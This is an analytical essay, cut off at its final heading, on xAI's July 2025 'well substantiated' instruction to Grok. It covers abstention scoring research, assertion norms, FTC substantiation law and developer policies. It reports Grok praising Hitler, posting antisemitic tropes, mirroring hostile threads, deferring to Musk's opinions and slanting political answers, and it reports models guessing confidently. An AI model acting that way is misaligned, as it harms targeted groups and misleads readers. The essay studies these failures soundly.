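# Who decides whether a claim counts as substantiated in a language model's reasoning

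## The Grok instruction of July 2025 and what it left open

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, told its chatbot Grok that its responses "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", but only "as long as they are well substantiated". The Verge reported the wording in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* (2025). The instruction sets an evidence condition, meaning that it permits a statement only if the evidence for it is good enough. People often set such conditions for each other. A newspaper editor may tell a reporter to print an accusation only with documents behind it, and the editor then reads the documents. xAI's instruction did not assign anyone else to check the evidence, so that job fell to Grok, the same program that would make the claim.

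Two days after the line appeared, Grok was praising Adolf Hitler on X, Musk's social network. The connection between the two events is weaker than many observers thought that week, but the episode left an unusually full public record of an evidence condition in use. The record includes several successive wordings, a technical account from the company and a newspaper's attempt to test the prompts from outside.

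### What a system prompt does

Grok runs on a language model, a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Developers usually then adjust the model by reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, people or other programs score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Both stages change the model itself and are slow and expensive.

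A system prompt is text that the developer places ahead of the user's messages to direct the responses, as The Verge explained in *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* (2025). Changing it does not alter the model itself, so a developer can rewrite it in minutes and see different behaviour at once. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*, quotes Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, as saying that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

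A prompt cannot enforce a condition the way ordinary software does. The words "well substantiated" go into the model together with the user's question and make some continuations likelier than others, but they do not trigger a routine that checks each claim against a file of evidence. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, doubts that models "precisely understand their system prompts". That is too sweeping, since models follow many instructions well, such as an instruction to answer in French. But following this one also requires a judgement about the world.

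Some models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, is one of these models. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) describes it as working step by step and listing each stage in plain language. If such a model weighs the evidence for a claim, an outsider would hope to see this in the chain of thought.

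### From the 4 July weekend to the revised wording

Outsiders could read the July instruction only because xAI had started publishing its system prompts on GitHub after a scandal in May 2025. Grok had begun bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

In June Musk objected to another of Grok's answers, that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and more deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR notes that this has been true since at least 2001. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", promised to fix it, and asked X users to send in statements for training that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Czopek reports that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist, that Michelle Obama is a man, and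 that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. The people who sent in these claims presumably thought they were well substantiated.

On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the weekend a user asked whether a particular group was behind ideological themes in Hollywood films. Grok answered yes, pointed to Jewish executives at the major studios, and added, "Critics substantiate that this overrepresentation influences content with progressive ideologies". In the same few days it blamed Musk's and Donald Trump's cuts to the weather services for deaths in the Texas floods, and gave percentages, so its new answers did not favour only one side.

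The "well substantiated" line went up on Sunday 6 July at 7:01 pm US Eastern time, according to The Verge, though *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites a programmer who dated the change to Monday. Other lines added with it instructed Grok to look for diverse sources on current events and statistics, to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and never to mention these instructions unless a user asked directly.

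The worst posts came on Tuesday 8 July. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had mocked children who died in the floods, and Grok replied with an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure could best "deal with this problem", Grok named Hitler, and in reply to a follow-up question it described camps approvingly. It also began calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched the bot off that afternoon and removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt the same day.

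The instruction returned within a week in a stricter form. A copy of the Grok 4 prompt titled *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025) allows politically incorrect claims if they are "well substantiated with empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes the same text. On 15 July, The Verge's *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* (2025) described the instruction as briefly removed and then restored. The exact dates are hard to establish because xAI maintains separate prompts for its products, including the Grok 4 assistant, Grok 3 and the bot that replies on X, and did not change them all at the same time.

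The stricter form did not last. *Safety Instructions* (pre63, 2025), a user's copy of a Grok 4 prompt last edited in December 2025, has the original "as long as they are well substantiated" and nothing about empirical evidence or anecdotes. The newest Grok prompt in elifuzz's online archive, *grok* (2026), dates from 17 February and doesn't contain even that permission. It lets Grok discuss "empirical statistics about groups" but forbids it to "substantiate or even 'steelman' slurs or tropes targeting any group" (to steelman a position is to put it in its strongest form). The July wording allowed a claim if the evidence was good enough, but the February wording bans slurs whatever the evidence, so the model only has to recognise a slur to apply it.

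It is not publicly known whether any Grok prompt in use at the end of 2026 still has the line. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks xAI's public collection, showed in May 2026 that the collection had gone six months without an update. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that of the eight companies it compared, only xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their leading models. Any of the other six (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers) may use an evidence condition that no outsider has read.

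### xAI's explanation

xAI gave its account on 12 July, in a long statement on X that the page *groks instructies* reproduces. It put the cause in "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", that is, in software that assembles the bot's instructions before they reach the model. The update went live at about 11 in the evening Pacific time on 7 July and stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 the next afternoon. During those hours the software appended a set of old, discarded instructions to whatever else Grok received. The underlying language model, xAI wrote, had nothing to do with it.

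To find out which instructions had caused the fault, xAI ran ablations, which means removing a component and running the system again to see whether the fault disappears. It named three instructions. The first was that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was to understand the tone, context and language of the post Grok was answering and to reflect them. The third was to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these together made Grok put engagement above its "core values" and reinforce whatever leanings a thread already had, including hate speech. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a similar remark Musk made on 9 July, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

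The mechanism is plausible, because a bot instructed to match the tone of a thread will do badly in a thread full of neo-Nazis, and NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts were goading it. But the statement gives no figures for how many threads xAI replayed or how often the bad replies came back with each line included or removed. Nobody outside xAI could repeat the work either. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about not being afraid to offend appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, and that xAI updated the public collection by hand. The published prompts were therefore never a complete record of what Grok had been told, a possibility The Verge had acknowledged the day after the change.

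### Whether the line caused the posts

The available evidence does not show that the "well substantiated" line caused the antisemitic posts. The line arrived with other new instructions and overlapped with a set that outsiders could not see. The only people able to test the lines separately blamed other ones. xAI also put the line back within days, which suggests it did not believe the line had produced the praise for Hitler.

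Several observers still suspected this line, mostly because of the timing. On 10 July, in *14 posts tagged "grok"*, the independent AI researcher Simon Willison wrote that his best guess was that the trouble came from this line and the one about media bias. Two days later he added xAI's competing account to the post. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* reports that Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council voiced the same suspicion when xAI removed the line. The removal looked like an admission, but a company in such a scandal might well delete every suspect sentence before investigating.

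A better reason for doubt is that xAI's dates do not account for all the replies. *Did You Try 'Improved' Grok* (Amin, 2025) described the replies about "Jewish execs" on the morning of 7 July in India, some 27 hours before the faulty code went live, so the code change cannot explain them. They do not show that the "well substantiated" line was responsible either, since The Verge places them before xAI published it. The line may have been in use before it was public, given the manual updating, or something else may have changed over that weekend, but nobody outside xAI can tell.

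The New York Times came closest to a controlled test by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that Grok under the May prompt declined to answer "without neutral statistics" when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that "data and analysis suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents". A business version of Grok without these instructions gave much more neutral answers across the question set.

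So the July prompt did change answers, and it moved the answer on the violence question away from the research but kept research vocabulary. This matters more here than the Hitler posts, which no reader would mistake for careful weighing of evidence. The test does not isolate the effect of the "politically incorrect" line, because the 6 July prompt also contained the instruction about media bias. The Decoder also reports that the rightward drift sped up under a prompt of 11 July, after xAI had withdrawn the "politically incorrect" permission and before it restored it to the public bot. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times's finding that by 11 July more than half the answers had moved right but about a third had moved left.

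The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected to blaming any prompt. He argued that a small prompt change does not push other companies' models into Nazism, so if one did that to Grok, the deeper fault was looser safety work on the model. Musk nearly conceded this. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces his 12 July post, in which he wrote of spending hours on the system prompt and finding "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". This is hard to reconcile with xAI's statement that same day that the cause was independent of the model.

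The line that xAI blamed and the line that observers blamed gave Grok nearly the same permission to defy political correctness. The main difference is that only one required evidence. If xAI's dates are right, both lines were in force on 8 July, so the evidence requirement did not prevent the posts, whatever caused them.

### What the wording does not settle

Musk's critics and defenders argued mostly about the words "politically incorrect", but "well substantiated" is harder to interpret. xAI explained that phrase only once, in the short-lived version that required empirical evidence and ruled out anecdotes. Even that version left much open about what counts as evidence. The Hollywood reply began with a statement about who founded and runs the big studios, which a person can check against company records. It then made a claim about subversive influence, supported only by the assertion that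 "critics substantiate" it. A requirement for empirical evidence is easy to apply to the first statement, but it gives no guidance on whether that statement supports the accusation, and prejudice of this kind usually goes wrong in that inference.

xAI also did not say how much evidence is enough, and Grok's own posts show how much the standard can vary. In May, Grok had said it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust "without primary evidence", although historians have documented few events so thoroughly. In July, it accepted a claim about Jewish film executives on the word of unnamed critics. Grok had different prompts at those times, so the comparison is loose. But "well substantiated" excludes neither standard, and anyone who can choose a different standard for each claim can reach almost any conclusion and still say they are following the rule.

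The sentence also leaves open who decides whether a claim is substantiated. Later instructions favoured leaving that to the model. From mid-July, xAI told Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis", a line it added after users caught Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions before answering. Readers of Grok's posts on X could not easily judge for themselves. The replies usually run to fewer than 450 characters, and one of the old instructions that came back on 7 July told Grok to provide no links or citations, so for those 16 hours it was supposed to have good evidence for its provocative claims without showing readers the sources.

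xAI made no provision for a wrong verdict. Grok's replies went straight to a public network, where other people found the errors and xAI deleted some of the posts afterwards. On the evening of 8 July, the Grok account announced a ban on hate speech "before Grok posts on X". That check screens only for hatefulness, so a courteous answer with false figures on political violence would still go through.

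## What "substantiated" means, and how it differs from true, believed and confident

A claim is substantiated if the available evidence supports it to some standard, so the answer can change if the claim, the evidence or the standard changes. Suppose a reporter has two named witnesses to a bribe. Her editor may decide that their testimony is enough to print the story, while a jury may decide that it isn't enough to convict. Her readers have less evidence for the claim than she does because they haven't seen the witness statements. xAI's phrase "well substantiated" specified neither the evidence nor the standard, which left Grok to decide both.

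Whoever applies the standard reaches one of three support verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or is insufficient to settle it. A speaker who finds the evidence insufficient need not think the claim false, but under an evidence condition she may not assert it. AI researchers use the term "abstention" for withholding the assertion, and in most experiments it means replying "I don't know".

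It is often unclear what body of evidence a language model's claim rests on. A model with a search tool can retrieve documents and base its claim on them, but a model without one has only the user's text and the patterns it learned in training, which it usually cannot trace to their source documents. A sentence it produces readily may come from a thousand journal articles or from one forum post that was copied many times.

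### True, believed or confident, and still unsubstantiated

A claim can be true without any support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts the model gave three different dates, all wrong. A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries. If one of these dates had been right, the claim would have been true but no better supported than the false ones.

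A claim can also be substantiated and false. From the 1920s until 1956, biologists taught that human cells contain 48 chromosomes, when they actually contain 46. Researchers had counted 48 under the microscope, and others had repeated the count and agreed. A student who wrote 48 in a 1950 exam made a false claim that was as well substantiated as almost anything else in her textbook.

Confidence also differs from substantiation. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same work, reports what three models answered when asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund that it described as trading on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none had a source.

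Researchers can measure a model's confidence by reading off the probability it assigns to its answer or by asking it how sure it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures in four models and found them only loosely related, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4. Still, in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that probability predicted errors closely once the researchers had rescaled it. But confidence is a fact about the model, so an outsider has to check the model's record before treating its confidence as a reason to accept the claim.

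Believing a claim doesn't substantiate it. The X users who told Musk that second-hand smoke does not exist presumably believed it, but their belief added nothing to the evidence. Philosophers have long disputed whether language models believe anything, but the definition of substantiation doesn't depend on the answer.

### When the evidence is real but does not carry the claim

These cases are easy to sort because the support is either present or missing. Cases with genuine evidence and accurate citations are harder.

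Suppose a study finds that people who drink coffee live longer than people who don't, and a writer cites it for the claim that coffee lengthens life. The study is real and on topic, and the writer reports its numbers correctly. But it supports only a weaker claim, because coffee drinkers may differ from other people in income, health or other ways. Someone who checks only that the source is real and on topic will miss this problem. The checker also has to compare what the source establishes with the exact wording of the claim, including words like "causes", "most" and "always", and Grok's Hollywood reply failed that comparison.

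The other hard case is evidence that is cited accurately but selectively, when the evidence as a whole points the other way. Suppose twenty teams test a useless drug, and each counts as a success any result that chance alone would produce one time in twenty. On average one team will report that the drug works, and the probability that at least one does is about 64%. If only one does, a writer who cites just that trial can describe it accurately, and it even supports her claim as worded. But she has left out the other nineteen trials, and nobody can discover that by reading the one she cited.

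The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's remedy was a requirement of total evidence, under which people must judge a claim on all the relevant evidence they have. If that included everything they could find, they would have to keep searching forever, so a usable standard has to specify how hard to look for contrary evidence before stopping. This matters for politically contested claims because so much has been published on crime, immigration or vaccines that a capable search tool will find some real document supporting nearly any position.

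### Turning the standard into a number

One part of the standard, how sure the speaker must be, can be made exact. Kalai and colleagues approached this problem by looking at how tests are scored. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's small model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Another small OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, ranks lower by right answers, with 16.0%, but it got only 20.8% wrong because it declined to answer most of the rest.

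Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself and to penalise errors to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The denominator is positive for any t below 1, so answering has a higher expected score than staying silent only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should stay silent.

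| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if p = 0.7 | Expected score if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2. That is a slip, since a penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two-thirds, and the 2026 version has 3.)

Other scoring rules create the same incentive. The 2026 version gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. This rule is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, and notes that such a rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its true probability of success.

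This rule is much clearer than "well substantiated". Two people who know p can agree on what the rule required, even if they disagree about whether the model should have answered.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The 2026 paper reports a trial of four leading models of the time (Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4). All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose. For Grok 4, stating the rule raised the average score under a penalty of 1 from 0.02 to 0.22 points per question. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence, and it is hard to explain otherwise.

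GPT-4o erred in the opposite direction, by passing too often. Kumaran and colleagues gave it four-option multiple-choice questions and told it to pass whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Abstention again rose with the threshold. But at a threshold of 46%, the model passed about half the time even when it was about 80% confident. Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that GPT-4o passed on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. Even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that followed the rule would have answered every question.

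Moon's own experiment shows that a high abstention rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is following the threshold it was given. The experiment covered 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point with that line in place, and slightly lowered it without the line.

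To check whether the models simply didn't know how likely they were to be right, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The model then only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored much higher, at 0.46 and 0.31, but their decisions about their own answers still barely changed with the threshold. Moon tested no leading commercial models, so the results may not apply to them.

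Training can help a model respond to different thresholds, but earlier researchers failed when they tried to teach this to a single model using reinforcement learning with the penalty t/(1 − t). In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to how the usual training method adjusts scores. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the spread of scores within the group. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the adjusted scores are +1 and −1 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty was supposed to convey the threshold, but the division cancels it out.

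He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, where large penalties would otherwise have destabilised training. When the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. So a small model can learn to adjust to the target, though this one fell short of the strictest target, which required it to be right on at least 90% of the questions it answered.

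Newer models have replaced all four that the 2026 trial tested, and they may well do better. The experiments show that a model's ability to read a stated threshold does not guarantee that it will follow it. A developer who writes "only if you are 90% sure" into a system prompt should measure how the model behaves at 50% and 90% before relying on the instruction.

### What a probability leaves out

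A probability threshold sets how likely a claim must be but doesn't specify what that likelihood should rest on. It is therefore not a standard of evidence, even if a model follows it perfectly.

Suppose 95 of the 100 workers at a warehouse walked out with stolen goods one night, and the cameras recorded the number but no faces. For any one worker, the claim "he stole" has a 95% chance of being true and passes a threshold of 0.9, though nobody has any evidence about him in particular. Most people would refuse to accuse him on this basis, and a newspaper that did so would be in trouble. Testimony from a witness who saw him carrying a box might not raise the probability above 95%, since witnesses make mistakes, but it would be the kind of evidence an accusation needs. The difference matters for the "politically incorrect" claims that xAI had in mind, because many of them are accusations against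 members of a group based on a statistic about the group.

Another problem is that the probability usually comes from the model itself. Kumaran and colleagues showed that this confidence can be changed directly, without new evidence. In Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, they identified a pattern of internal activity that separated high-confidence from low-confidence answers, then added or subtracted it while the model worked. Abstention fell from 66.5% when they lowered confidence to 7.0% when they raised it, and accuracy on the answered questions fell a little, from 59.2% to 53.7%. A confidence threshold would have accepted many more claims when confidence was raised, even though the questions and the evidence were the same.

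The scoring rule also depends on an answer key. SimpleQA questions have answers such as dates and names, so a grader can mark each reply right or wrong. The claim that a group "influences" the content of films has no such key, and two graders who agreed on every fact might still disagree about it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories and that the rule treats all errors as equally bad. They considered matching the penalty to the real harm of an error, but judged this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. Treating all errors as equally bad is reasonable for quiz questions, but someone would have to choose a higher t for an accusation against a named person and defend that choice.

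### Rules for asserting and rules for advertising

Philosophers have argued for decades about when a person may assert something. The best-known answer, from Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), is that you may assert only what you know. One argument for this rule is that "How do you know?" is a fair challenge to almost any flat statement, and a speaker who cannot answer it normally backs down. Another argument uses lotteries. If you hold one of a million tickets, I should not tell you before the draw that your ticket will lose, even though the chance that I'd be right is 999,999 in a million. I may say only that it will almost certainly lose. Williamson's explanation is that I don't know it will lose. Like the warehouse problem, this example suggests that no probability short of certainty is enough by itself to justify an assertion.

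Knowledge requires truth, so the student who wrote that humans have 48 chromosomes broke Williamson's rule. That seems harsh, since she did everything anyone could ask of her. Williamson can reply that she has an excellent excuse, but his rivals ask for justification instead of knowledge. Jennifer Lackey, in *Norms of Assertion* (2007), proposed that people should assert something only if it is reasonable for them to believe it and they assert it at least partly for that reason. Her main example is a schoolteacher who believes in creation on religious grounds, recognises that the scientific evidence favours evolution, and teaches her pupils evolution. She does not believe what she tells them, so she cannot know it, yet she seems to be doing her job properly.

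An instruction to say only what is well substantiated is much closer to Lackey's rule than to Williamson's, because it excuses the student and allows the teacher. It is also more practical for a language model, since a developer can inspect the evidence the model had at the time, whereas the truth may come out years later or never. Defenders of a justification rule still have to explain why long odds in a lottery are the wrong kind of justification for a flat assertion. Both rules let the speaker judge first whether a claim meets the standard. Listeners may object afterwards, but neither philosopher gives anyone the power to demand the evidence.

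American advertising law distinguishes a substantiated claim from a true one. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for their claims. The rule goes back to a case against the drug company Pfizer over an ointment advertised as anaesthetising the nerves in sunburned skin. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note on the decision, quotes the FTC's warning that a claim without prior support breaks the law whether or not it is true. A company that guesses right about its ointment has still broken the rule, just as a model that guesses a birthday correctly has still broken an instruction to answer only if it knows. The FTC reaffirmed the requirement after a public consultation opened in 1983, and Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) states it as current law.

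The FTC does not set one standard for every claim. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, it considers six things:

- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the benefits if the claim is true
- the consequences if it is false
- how easily the company could develop the evidence
- how much support experts in the field would consider reasonable

The benefits and the consequences play the same role as the penalty in the scoring rule. If a false claim does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the break-even probability is 0.9. But the last item on the list has no counterpart in the scoring rule. Venable describes a reasonable basis as the "level and type" of support that experts would find adequate, and a probability doesn't specify the type. For example, a headache remedy may need clinical trials even if its maker is sure it works.

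An advertisement's wording can also raise the standard of evidence it must meet. FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of "Two out of three doctors recommend ABC Pain Reliever", for which the company needs a reliable survey that found this. Under the FTC's policy, the company must have whatever evidence the advertisement communicates to consumers, even if only by implication. That rule also covers a writer who cites a weak study for a strong claim. A chatbot that writes "data and analysis suggest", as Grok did on political violence, implies that it has some data, and under the same rule it would need to have them.

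The comparison has limits. The rule covers objective claims about things a company can measure or verify, and much political speech is not of that kind. The advertiser also still judges its own evidence first, and the FTC may examine it only later or not at all. But the law requires the company to hold the evidence before the advertisement runs, whereas a model that writes from memory has no file of evidence that anyone could ask to see. The company must also expect that somebody with no interest in selling the ointment may ask for its evidence, and the FTC calls the decision on what is reasonable "the Commission's determination" in its statement.

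### What an evidence condition needs in order to constrain speech

An evidence condition constrains what a model says only if the model accurately judges whether the evidence supports a claim, if what it says depends on the evidence, and if its judgment does not depend on whether someone wants the claim. A model can meet any two of these requirements and fail the third. Even a model that meets all three can make false claims, as the chromosome count shows.

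One requirement is accuracy. A model that mistakes weak evidence for strong will accept unsubstantiated claims even when it follows its instruction as well as it can. Its verdict has to be right about the claim as worded and about the evidence as a whole, or the coffee study and the one lucky drug trial will both pass. The model also has to recognize when evidence is sufficient. If it finds everything insufficient, it never breaks the condition, but it is useless, and its developer will soon be tempted to loosen the instruction.

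An accurate verdict doesn't constrain a model that would have said the same thing anyway. Lackey's rule therefore requires the speaker to make the assertion at least partly because it is reasonable to believe. One can test this by changing the evidence and seeing whether the claim changes with it. If a model asserts that a policy reduced crime when shown a study that found a reduction, and asserts it just as firmly when shown a study that found none, the evidence played no part, however carefully the model discusses the study in its chain of thought. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 showed a mild version of this problem when they applied a threshold to a probability that Moon gave them, but hardly used the threshold when deciding on their own answers.

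A model's verdicts can be accurate on average without being independent of what the user or developer wants. Suppose a model judges 1,000 claims and gets 950 right, an accuracy of 95%. If the user or developer was hoping to hear 100 of those claims, and all 50 errors were approvals of claims in that group on poor evidence, then half the verdicts on the wanted claims are wrong. People wrote the evidence requirement for these claims, since nobody needs one to stop a model from asserting things that neither it nor anyone else has a reason to assert. The standard may rise with the harm a false claim would do, as it does for advertisers, but it should not fall because the claim is welcome.

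## Who is given the decision: the model, its maker or an outside authority

xAI left Grok to judge whether its own claims were well substantiated. Other developers have published longer instructions on the same subject, and since July 2025 the US government has set rules for the models it buys. All of these texts require claims to rest on evidence in some way, but they differ on who decides when the authorities disagree.

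For years the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, told readers that vaccines do not cause autism. In November 2025 it rewrote its web page to say that this statement was not evidence-based, because studies had not ruled out every possible link. Large studies in several countries had found no link, and the World Health Organization (WHO) reaffirmed the next month that the research shows no causal connection. Because the two bodies disagree, an instruction to follow official bodies no longer determines how a chatbot should answer this question.

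### What the developers and the government prescribe

xAI gave the model the most freedom. The July 2025 prompt that Willison copied from Grok 4 told it to search, on controversial questions, for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders". A few days later, as Willison (2025) recorded, xAI added that responses "must stem from your independent analysis". Under those lines Grok would have had to collect the CDC's page, the WHO's review and the opinions of anti-vaccine campaigners, then decide how much each was worth. xAI told it whose views to collect but not how to weigh them. These lines may no longer apply, since xAI has rewritten the prompt several times.

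OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) asked for evidence from reliable sources on factual questions, "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support". Where a topic had several significant views, the model was to give each one space according to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". The accepted view usually has the best evidence, but in 1956 new evidence contradicted the accepted human chromosome count. OpenAI also asked for the same reasoning and standards across similar cases. Its example was a geometry proof that should get the same mark whether the student's name is Mike or Maria. Applied to evidence, this rule would stop a model from requiring primary documents for one claim while accepting unnamed critics as support for another.

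Users and developers could override the objective default. If a user asked for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the model was supposed to write one and note the millions of deaths. OpenAI made an exception for ChatGPT, where outside companies may not introduce biases or omissions that would keep users from forming informed opinions.

OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier edition and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity remains a default that users and developers can change by asking for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one "merely from what it thinks they want to hear". Without this rule, a model could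 guess a user's politics and relax its standard to suit them, and this could pass for following the user's wishes.

The new edition also asks models to use more judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI wants them to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". A passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants, but this limit concerns people's aims. A model can let the user decide whether to send an angry email and still have to decide alone whether the facts in it are right.

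OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). In OpenAI's own tests against an earlier edition, its later GPT-5 models had an overall compliance score in the "mid-to-high 80s". That score covers the whole Spec, from privacy to self-harm, so it gives little idea of how well the models handle evidence.

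Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, goes further in letting the model disagree with official bodies. It published a constitution in January 2026 that it uses in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be as confident as evidence and sound reasoning warrant, even where that conflicts with an official scientific or government position. It also asks Claude to state plainly what the evidence makes clear, and to be reticent only on questions where values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. So on autism, Anthropic expects Claude to follow the studies rather than the CDC's new page.

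Anthropic trusts Claude's judgement much less when Claude might act on it. If Claude finds what looks like fraud in a company's accounts, Anthropic wants it to raise the concern or stop working. For now, it also wants Claude to rule out reporting the company to outsiders without permission. Anthropic reasons that Claude often sees only part of a situation and cannot easily check it, that someone may have planted the evidence to provoke it, and that plausible reasoning can lead to a harmful conclusion. The same problems arise when Claude only states a claim, but a reader can usually check a statement before anyone acts on it. That justifies more freedom to speak about vaccines, where the studies are public, but it is a weaker justification for accusing a named person, because an accusation does harm as soon as people read it.

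Google relies more on outside authority. Under its public guidance, the Gemini app should present a range of views on matters that primary or authoritative sources cannot verify, which implies that it may state what those sources can verify without presenting other views. Google also trains Gemini 2.5 to avoid medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus, according to its 2025 technical report on the model. This works well while the authorities agree, but after November 2025, either Gemini or someone at Google had to decide whether the CDC still counted as authoritative on autism.

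On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order setting rules for the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor failed to comply, the vendor pays to remove the model.

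The order leaves the decision to the customer but provides no method for settling a disputed fact. A health agency official testing a model on vaccines and autism would have to decide whether contradicting the CDC showed truth-seeking or breached the contract.

### Arguments for and against each judge

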